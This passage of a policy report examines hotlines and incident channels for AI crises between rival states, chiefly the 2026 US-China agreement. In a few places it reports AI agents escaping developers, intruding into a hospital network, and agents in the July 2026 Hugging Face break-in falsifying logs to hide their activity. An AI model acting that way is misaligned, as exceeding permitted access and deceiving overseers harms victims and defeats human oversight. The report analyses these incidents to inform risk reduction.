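Researchers know about these cases partly because something went wrong or because an official chose to talk. Ruhl notes that most crisis communication is classified and that nobody can observe how the same crises would have gone without hotlines. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, but scholars have easy access only to the messages from 1967. The public record may be missing quiet successes as well as messages that made matters worse.

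Leaders also choose when to use a channel. Kosygin and Johnson wanted to avoid a war with each other in June 1967, which may explain both why they exchanged messages and why they did not fight each other. Most accounts of the failed calls to Beijing come from frustrated Americans. The cases are better evidence of what can delay or block a message than of how often a channel prevents a war.

### A time budget for the first message

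Suppose A wants to tell B that nobody ordered its vessel to fire. A must detect the shooting, find out that no commander ordered it, and clear a message. The message then has to reach B's capital, where someone translates it and commanders decide how to respond. If $D$ is the time before B takes a step that it cannot undo, the message helps only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{clear}}+t_{\text{send}}+t_{\text{translate}}+t_{\text{decide}}<D.$$

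The table compares a well-prepared center with a slow exchange. The figures for the center are guesses. Three of the figures for the slow exchange are based roughly on the hotline cases: the ten-hour wait in Moscow in 1967, Washington's overnight response in 1973, and a message from Brezhnev two days later. That message began arriving shortly after 9 p.m. and reached the White House Situation Room at 11:35 p.m., according to the U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

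| Stage | Prepared center | Slow exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Internal diagnosis | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Clearance | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| Transmission | 1 minute | 2.5 hours |
| Translation | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Total | 51 minutes | 25.5 hours |

Modern equipment has cut transmission time, but transmission accounts for only a tenth of the slow total. Faster clearance would save the most time. A could authorise its duty officers in advance to send a short first message, such as "we did not order this shot and have told our other vessels to hold fire". Twenty minutes might be enough to establish that much. Finding the cause could take weeks, as it did in India, so A should not wait for an explanation before sending the first message.

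Even the prepared center would be too slow for some events. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take half that time or less. Two automated systems can exchange fire in seconds. Setting up a call on the US-Chinese defence line requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. That wait alone is more than 50 times the prepared center's total time.

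A center can thus help before an incident, by announcing patrols and tests, and after the first shots. It cannot interrupt the first clash between machines, so the navies would have to prevent that by agreeing on distances and on limits to when the software may fire. A center matters most in the next hour or so, while B's commanders are deciding whether to move aircraft or strike back. Over the following days, it could send corrections and answer questions. If the incident instead involved one of A's AI agents inside B's network, A might have more time to send a warning, provided it recognizes the agent as its own before B retaliates.

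## What kinds of center have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have proposed rules of behaviour for uncrewed ships and aircraft, hotlines for AI incidents, and a civilian center that would exchange technical notices. Most adapt a Cold War agreement. The proposals differ mainly on whether armed forces or civilian agencies should handle the messages. That choice largely determines whether one state could use the arrangement to tell another about its own uncrewed vessel.

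### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between American and Soviet warships, gave the two navies ways to communicate about their ships' movements, and set up regular consultations. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a version for uncrewed craft in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), as an idea to study rather than a recommendation. Under their "international autonomous incidents agreement", states would follow common rules when their uncrewed craft meet a rival's forces. They could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, hold military talks about any questions, and use a hotline during an incident.

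The comparison with 1972 works because the rules would cover behaviour that the other side can see. B can use radar to check whether A's vessel came closer than the rules allow, even though B cannot inspect the vessel's software. B can therefore tell that A broke a rule without knowing whether a person or a program made the decision.

Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old European rules for wartime encounters at sea. Captains were often out of reach of their governments, so states agreed on which ships captains could attack, how to mark ships, and how to treat the crews. An uncrewed vessel that has lost contact is also out of its government's reach, but it lacks a captain's ability to notice when orders no longer make sense.

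They think the best rules are those that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. A navy could declare that its uncrewed ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy did this and every system worked, no machine would start a fight. But the declaration would not have saved B's patrol boat, because the uncrewed vessel malfunctioned. Prize law broke down in the First World War, when submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

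CNAS fellow Thomas Shugart writes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, although Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s. Similar US-Chinese agreements have not stopped dangerous encounters. Shugart still favors building on these agreements because the two navies already accept their basic rules.

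Shugart recommends that the United States and its allies first declare rules for their own uncrewed craft, then negotiate small changes to the US-Chinese agreements, and later seek a fuller deal. That deal would include radio frequencies for communicating with uncrewed craft and a promise not to blind their navigation sensors. He also wants uncrewed craft to have a way to signal that their operators have lost control of them.

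The support for this idea is less independent than it looks. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. Christian Ruhl, who discloses that he manages the fund that paid for the study, cites it as a sign that experts support such measures. But Horowitz and Scharre published their proposal before the grant, and Ruhl notes that the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, also suggested such an agreement.

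### Hotlines for AI incidents

Ruhl proposes either a hotline for both civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. In one of his scenarios, an American craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells its Chinese counterpart that whatever the craft is doing is unintended.

He also takes the US-Soviet agreement of 1971 as a model, because it covered nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could require notice of new AI-enabled military systems and of major training runs, the computing work that produces a new model. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure line to China, also modelled on the Moscow hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*.

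Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline. He is worried about automated cyber exchanges, in which one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating, which may be the only honest answer in the first few minutes.

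Jiang takes part in a dialogue run since 2019 by Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The participants don't speak for their governments, and neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals. Another paper from the dialogue, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, breaks a crisis into four phases: a technical failure or a government decision, the action that follows, its effects, and the other state's response. A center could help mainly in the last phase, before the harmed state retaliates.

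Colin Kahl and Sun Chenghao respond to Sisson in the same paper. Kahl suggests notices of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by reports on the safety lessons. He also suggests that the two sides agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. Sun, of Tsinghua, suggests advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Both the American and the Chinese expert want routine military notices, which would give a center work to do between crises.

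### A civilian AI Risk Reduction Center

The proposal closest to the NRRC model is a provisional 2026 design by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The State Department would lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

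Elmgren and Koh propose a center that two governments would use to share technical facts about urgent incidents. The governments would also use it for routine exchanges, to stay in practice. Its rules would have three tiers, based on an industry group's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The governments would not use the center to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

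In a later, broader IAPS plan, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. They base it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Their dialogue would have military and non-military subgroups.

| Proposal | Host | What the states would exchange | Form |
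|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Armed forces | Notices of deployments, questions about behaviour, incident messages | Written rules, binding or not |
| Ruhl | Not specified | Incident messages, possibly notices of training runs and new military systems | New hotline, or agreed use of existing ones |
| Jiang | Armed forces | Messages about AI incidents | Hotline |
| Elmgren and Koh | Civilian agencies | Urgent technical notices and routine information | Voluntary but formally recognised |
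| Godek and Elmgren | Both, in subgroups | Definitions, information, notices and reviews | Standing dialogue |

### Two states or many

Elmgren and Koh want only the United States and China to take part, because these two lead in advanced AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. Shugart also says that two states can reach agreement more easily than a larger group, and adds that others may follow if two leading powers go first.

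However, other navies also use uncrewed vessels, and a pact between Washington and Beijing would not help if A and B were two other countries. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is working on a framework of confidence-building measures for states in general because it considers a blanket ban on military AI unrealistic (UNIDIR 2023). *AI and International Security* (Puscas 2023) maps the risks that such measures would have to address. The framework could establish common expectations among many states, but it would not by itself give A's duty officer anyone to call.

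China may also prefer a larger group. Shugart finds that China favours multilateral over bilateral verification. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wants Britain, France and Russia to join the US-Chinese position that people must control nuclear weapons, and rejects the idea that the two countries should run AI governance as a "G2".

States can combine multilateral rules with bilateral communication lines. Navies in the western Pacific jointly wrote a code for unplanned encounters at sea, and the United States and China then cited it in their agreements with each other. Many states could likewise write rules for uncrewed vessels together, while each pair of rivals keeps its own line for exchanging messages.

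### Narrow notices or wider exchange

A narrow channel gives the two sides less to argue about. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-Chinese talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice and to leave out export controls. They also want technical experts to join the senior officials, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* also argues for starting small, citing civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where practical measures came before broader rules.

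A center that reports only major emergencies may have nothing to send for years. Its staff would get out of practice, and the receiving country would have no past messages by which to judge the first one. Sending notices of patrols and exercises would solve this problem, but it would also reveal more to a rival. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence may expose weaknesses or raise fears of spying. Giving only a date and a broad area seems a reasonable compromise, because the rival's sensors would probably detect a large exercise anyway.

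Some experts propose going further and having countries exchange information on how they test AI. CNAS (2024) considers sharing testing standards politically achievable because it mostly concerns civilian uses. Sharing them would improve general understanding, but it would not give one country's navy notice that another's vessels will be in its waters next week.

### Voluntary practice or formal agreement

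Elmgren and Koh prefer a voluntary channel because neither side would give up anything to join. They still want both governments to recognise it formally, fund it and provide for its renewal. Horowitz and Scharre think their rules could work without being legally binding, but want them in writing so that everyone knows what to expect. They also warn that if a country trusts a formal code of conduct and holds back its own weapons, it will be exposed if its rival cheats. They expect democracies to comply more often than other states.

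War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) favors voluntary measures over arms control but concedes that states can easily abandon voluntary measures. Russia, for example, announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document.

The danger Horowitz and Scharre describe arises when a code leads a state to limit its weapons, which a duty to send notices does not require. The NRRCs' record also supports a small formal duty, since their staff sent thousands of required messages a year and very few optional ones. A and B could require notice of armed uncrewed patrols and leave explanations of accidents voluntary. Shugart would let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from the rules at any time, except for rules on nuclear weapons. Such a clause makes an agreement easier to sign, but B might take a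 sudden exemption as a sign that A is preparing to attack.

### Civilian or military host

Elmgren and Koh choose civilian agencies partly because they expect political disputes to disrupt military contacts more than civilian ones. China did cut back military contact in 2022 and 2023, but its civilian officials have also been slow to take American calls, as its president was in 1999 and its foreign ministry was in 2001.

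Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. This would apply to both kinds of host, because a foreign ministry official would have to wait for the same decision as a naval officer.

Technical knowledge is a better reason for a civilian host. If an AI agent escapes from a company in one country and enters a hospital network in another, CAISI or a similar body can contact the developer, while a naval headquarters would be unlikely to know whom to ask. But the agency must first hear about the incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

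It is also unclear which American agency would be in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models, let alone for talking with China about their risks. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles.

The armed forces have the facts about a weapon. A's navy receives the vessel's data and can order the other vessels to hold fire, but a civilian testing agency may never have seen the software. Horowitz and Scharre add that officers can ask each other direct questions in private, with less pressure to look strong in public. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* calls for the US and Chinese governments to reduce the risks of AI-enabled military systems.

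Sun is more cautious in his 2026 article. He would deepen the military principles the two countries already share and not rush into substantive military talks, because trust is low and strategic weapons are too sensitive. He sees more room for cooperation in civilian fields. He is judging what the two governments will accept, not how dangerous military accidents are. Civilian talks could succeed for years without making a clash at sea less likely.

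The civilian design also excludes incidents that are "clearly adversarial" and attributed to a state. Elmgren and Koh want both sides to see the channel as a way to manage shared risks, and accusations would make that harder. But the exclusion leaves out deliberate cyber operations and attacks with autonomous weapons, which are a large part of what rival armed forces worry about. A weapon's malfunction is not excluded in itself, but if state A's weapon malfunctions, state B may blame A's government before anyone knows the cause. If that accusation takes the incident out of scope, A can't use the channel to explain what happened.

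A and B could avoid this by letting the owner of an AI system report any suspected malfunction, whatever the other side calls it. A might falsely report a malfunction to excuse a deliberate attack, but it could tell the same lie over a hotline.

### The uncrewed vessel under two designs

Suppose A and B have set up the civilian center that Elmgren and Koh describe. After the vessel fires on the patrol boat, A's navy has to tell the center in A's foreign ministry. The center's staff must then decide whether the shooting is the kind of event the center handles. The shooting may be too small to count as an AI incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, and B may already be calling it an attack.

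If the staff send a notice, it goes to B's foreign ministry, which has to pass it to B's navy. The notice could get stuck at the ministry, as Norway's rocket notice did in Moscow in 1995. If the staff decide the shooting is out of scope, A must use another channel, and one like the US-Chinese defence line would be too slow.

Now suppose A and B have an autonomous incidents agreement with a military hotline. A's navy would have announced the patrol beforehand, and both sides would know how close the vessel could come to other ships. After the shooting, A's naval duty officer writes directly to B's naval headquarters. The agreement clearly covers the incident because it involves an autonomous vessel in disputed waters, so nobody has to settle the cause before using the hotline. The officer can report that the cause is under investigation and that the other vessels have orders to hold fire.

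The military design is therefore better for this incident, provided that B's officers are allowed to answer. It would be much worse for the incident with the AI agent in the hospital. If the agent had entered B's defence ministry, A might need both designs, because A would not know at first whether the agent belonged to a company or to A's own armed forces.

### What a military counterpart would need

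A military center would need staff on duty at all hours who can reach the commanders of uncrewed forces and have permission to send a short first message. That permission may be the hardest requirement for China to meet, since Freeman writes that low-ranking Chinese officers have little freedom to take the initiative with Americans. Sending a fixed message preapproved by the leadership would require less initiative from a junior officer than holding a telephone conversation.

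The two sides would also need common terms. Kahl proposes agreed definitions of accidental or unauthorised disruption and destruction, so that officers do not have to negotiate them after an incident. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries might otherwise use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. If one side reports that its vessels are under human control, the other needs to know whether someone approves each shot or only watches a screen.

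Kahl would add a way to verify text and voice messages, in case someone uses AI to imitate an officer. This would prove who sent a message, but not that the message is true. Shugart's proposed signal for loss of control might reach B's crew without waiting for either capital, if the vessel itself could broadcast it. The signal would work only if the vessel or its operators noticed the fault, and the classifier that mistook the patrol boat for an attacker probably gave no warning.

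### One center or two

Judging by the NRRCs, one center could serve both civilians and the armed forces. The American center has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy, while the Russian center is in the defence ministry. The two countries never had to choose the same kind of host agency. Elmgren and Koh propose an AI center modeled on the American one, but with a deputy from CAISI instead of the military officer. A center with both a military deputy and a CAISI deputy could receive a report about any AI system before anyone knew who owned it.

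A single center would also be a single point of failure. If China cut off military contacts over Taiwan, it might stop the notices about runaway civilian agents too. Godek and Elmgren avoid part of this risk by giving military and civilian officials separate subgroups and by sending military AI problems in the physical world through existing defence channels, which would first need to become much faster.

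The most promising arrangement may be two communication lines that use the same message format. The navies would run one and civilian agencies the other. Each line would have its own staff and agreement, so a government could suspend one and leave the other open. Each office would have to accept any incident report and pass it to the right people in its own government. A's duty officer could then send the first message about the vessel on whichever line was working.

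## What have the United States and China agreed on AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and China also announced work on a separate memorandum about military crises. As announced, this comes close to the arrangement that would suit A and B best, with one civilian line and one military line. But the public commitment to the AI channel is a single sentence, and the two governments have not announced which offices will run it, what each side will report, or whether the other has to answer.

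### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*). The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised discussion of AI risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

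The delegations also differed in expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander write that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. An incident channel could fail in the same way if an engineer in Washington reports that an AI agent has reached servers in Shanghai, and the diplomat who receives the message in Beijing first has to find someone who understands it.

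In August 2024 the two governments agreed in principle to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. But MacCarthy and Schonander describe the May 2026 summit as a chance to restart the dialogue, so the second round either never happened or did not keep the dialogue going.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the statement took more than a year to negotiate (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). He writes that Chinese officials are wary of American proposals for reducing risk, and that China had to differ openly with Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

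Sullivan calls the result significant because it showed that the two rivals could manage a risk together, though he is judging his own work. If one sentence that required neither side to give anything up took a year, the details of an incident channel could take longer. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the statement was not a formal agreement. Each government already wanted people to control its nuclear weapons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. Unlike a promise of that kind, a promise to warn a rival needs an office to carry it out.

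### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent was talking about misuse and Guo about developing the technology and governing it better, but neither promised a communication line for AI incidents.

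The American proposal for an AI incident alert system became public in September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the discussions as part of consultations on the economy and trade. Bessent then said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). According to the Arabic news site Arab48, his examples of the risks were agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

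Trump and Xi were vaguer. Before the summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times. Xi said at the White House that people must always control the development of AI. On 25 September, the last day of the visit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its list of results late that night.

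### Comparing the two texts

The White House states the American commitment in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the relevant lines of both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
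| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments agree on the substance. Both said in September that they would set up the channel, and neither claimed it was already working. The White House treats the dialogue as already existing, which is defensible because officials had met the weekend before.

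The different names could cause trouble later. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people. If officials took the word literally, an "SI incident" would exclude the software on A's vessel and nearly everything else in use. They probably don't intend this, since Trump adopted the term as a new name for AI. The American text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. Neither government defines "incident" in these lines, so two duty officers could disagree about whether a faulty targeting program counts, even if both want to use the channel.

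China's one-page statement, which also covered the military memorandum, gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation, that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel was evidently still unfinished. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This account comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which was published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik but quotes Bessent at some length.

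Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper says the two sides have "agreed in principle to explore" the incident mechanism, which is weaker than the September wording. Because the phrase is a journalist's and not a government's, it does not show that either side has backed away, but nobody in Shenzhen announced that the channel had opened.

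The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not explain what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Bessent was more specific in a television interview on 20 November, when he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that neither side should start a major military operation without a person involved.

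Under the first commitment, a person would have to take part before A's vessel fired at anything. Under the second, the vessel could fire on its own, because a single shot at a patrol boat is not a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it might mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer switched the system on that morning.

The Straits Times's paraphrase of Beijing's account mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. Chinese officials may think the general phrase covers the armed forces. But the much narrower nuclear statement took over a year to negotiate, so it would be surprising if China had accepted a rule for all military decisions in a one-hour meeting that also covered trade and Iran. Until China confirms the rule in its own words, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's understanding of what Xi said.

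It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. VOA had expected the session to take place during or around the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times, KJZZ and AsiaOne describe the leaders' discussions but don't mention a meeting of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What is public and what is not

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Arab48 found that the American text named no agencies and no procedure, and the Greek news site InfoCom found that it gave no starting date. Later announcements supplied few of these details.

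| Question | Public answer by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents trigger a message? | "Serious" ones, in Bessent's account, with no threshold |
| Which agencies host the channel? | None named |
| Who staffs it, and at what hours? | Nothing announced |
| What must a message contain? | Nothing announced |
| How fast must it go out? | "Promptly", in Bessent's account, with no time limit |
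| Must the other side reply? | Nothing announced |
| When does it open? | No date |
| Does it cover military systems? | Not stated |

The lack of a duty to reply could matter as much as the lack of triggers. So far Bessent has described a line for warnings, which the side that owns the AI system would send. Often, though, the victim will be the first to make contact. If Chinese technicians find an unfamiliar agent in a hospital network and trace it to an American data center, they will want to ask whether anyone in the United States recognises it. Without a duty to reply, American officials could leave the question unanswered for days while lawyers and intelligence agencies argue about it. If they had to confirm receipt within an hour, even without explaining anything, the Chinese government would at least know that someone was looking into it.

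The United States and China may have agreed on more than they have published, and they have had only two months to work out the details. With the NRRCs, almost two years passed between the U.S. and Soviet leaders' decision to study the idea and their foreign ministers' signing of an agreement. That agreement specified details such as yearly meetings and the speed of the satellite circuits. The lack of such details after two months is therefore not a sign of failure. But the JDEC also began with a presidential announcement, and its agreement was far more detailed than anything the United States and China have published on AI.

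### Are military systems covered?

Neither text includes or excludes military AI. The American proposal concerned incidents affecting national security, which could easily include a weapon that fires without orders. The rest of the evidence suggests the channel is mainly civilian. Bessent, a finance minister, negotiated it, and his examples were runaway agents and non-state hackers. The two armed forces also have their own working group and planned memorandum.

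The experts VOA interviewed mostly have similar views. Paul Triolo, the China specialist, expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks using AI as well as research accidents. That is broader than Elmgren and Koh's design, which would leave attacks by states to other channels. Sisson adds that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly.

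A rogue agent from a military laboratory would probably be in scope, because nobody could know its origin when the first message went out. A weapon that fires by mistake is a harder case. If A and B were the United States and China, no public rule would direct A's naval staff to use the AI channel after the shooting. The obvious alternative, the existing defence line, normally requires 48 hours' notice. Officials could close this gap with one sentence allowing either side to use the AI channel for any system, military or civilian, until both agree to move the matter elsewhere.

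### What a government has to hear first

A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of. If an American company loses control of an AI agent, the company has to notice, recognise the agent as its own and tell an official. The official then has to find the people running the channel. Triolo adds that even once companies have to report serious incidents at home, the two governments would still have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He expects dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions.

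The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how long it can take a company to recognise that its own agents are behind an attack. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA notes. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American government could not have explained the intrusion for at least a week, however good its line to Beijing was.

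Reporting rules written for domestic regulators may be too slow or too narrow for this purpose. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people were in imminent danger. Even 24 hours would be far too long for a government deciding whether to strike back at a server. A state office would also have to pass the report to Washington.

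China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, names AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. That is fast enough to be useful, but the rules mainly cover damage to networks in China. They would therefore help Beijing more in asking about an American AI agent in a Chinese hospital than in warning Washington about a Chinese agent in an American hospital.

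Open models make the problem worse because anyone can download, change and run them without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American power grid, the Chinese company that developed it could obey a strict reporting law and still have nothing to report. The Chinese government could truthfully say that it knew nothing about the attack, but the US government might not believe it.

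Armed forces need their own reporting chain. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (The White House, 2026) summarizes a June presidential memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping fielded systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Clear accountability would help A's navy establish that nobody had ordered its vessel to fire. The navy would still have to tell the people running the channel, and it has reasons to delay, since a report would admit a failure and might expose how the weapon works. A commander who expects punishment for a malfunction will want to be certain before reporting one, and by then the message may be too late to affect B's response.

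### A start, a symbol or the limit

Some observers see the September agreement as a useful beginning. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. By that standard the agreement has already achieved something, since the two governments had held no official talks solely on AI in Trump's second term until September.

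Asia Society was more sceptical even before the summit, arguing that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. The public record from September to November fits this criticism well. Trump and Xi met twice and announced a channel, a dialogue and guardrails, but no office that either side could call. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that a key test is whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements.

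Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire has called for agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development, but he still thinks the dialogue can help both governments understand the risks.

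McGuire may be right about limits on AI development, but a working incident channel needs only two offices, a message format and a regular test, which Washington and Moscow managed during the Cold War. Events in November suggest that some cooperation can survive the rivalry. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and the next day China threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met two days later. This is only weak evidence about the channel, because a summit that both presidents want is easier to protect than a technical office few people have heard of. Triolo expects that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it.

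## What could a center tell a rival about an AI system's behaviour?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced what a message over their AI channel would contain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. A center for military AI could pass on five kinds of information, from least to most sensitive: advance notice of tests and exercises, notice of an incident, general rules on when a system may fire or must stop, test results, and the logs of a particular event. More sensitive information could better explain a malfunction, but it would also be more useful to a rival trying to defeat the system.

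### Advance notice of tests and exercises

Suppose state A sends forty uncrewed boats to sea without telling anyone. State B's radar operators see them leave port and cannot tell whether this is a drill or an attack. A notice the day before would prevent that confusion, much as a launch notice does for a missile test. Besides the date and the area, B would want to know roughly how many boats will take part, whether they carry live weapons, whether they will run for long periods without contact with their operators, and whom to call if one strays. Puscas points out that an AI mistake in mission planning need not raise tensions between states, whereas a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense time may have grave consequences.

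The notice would tell B when and where to send ships that record A's radio and radar signals. B would probably detect a large exercise anyway, so A would give up little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz returned to his proposed autonomous incidents agreement and suggested that it could start from the existing US-Chinese talks about maritime incidents.

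Tests inside laboratories are harder to announce, because a company can't give notice of an escape it doesn't expect. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. In October 2026, security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways and that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models. Each government could still keep a list of the network addresses that large agent tests use, and check it when the other side asks about a strange program on its servers. The governments wouldn't need to exchange these lists, which could give a rival's hackers a set of targets.

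### Notice of an incident

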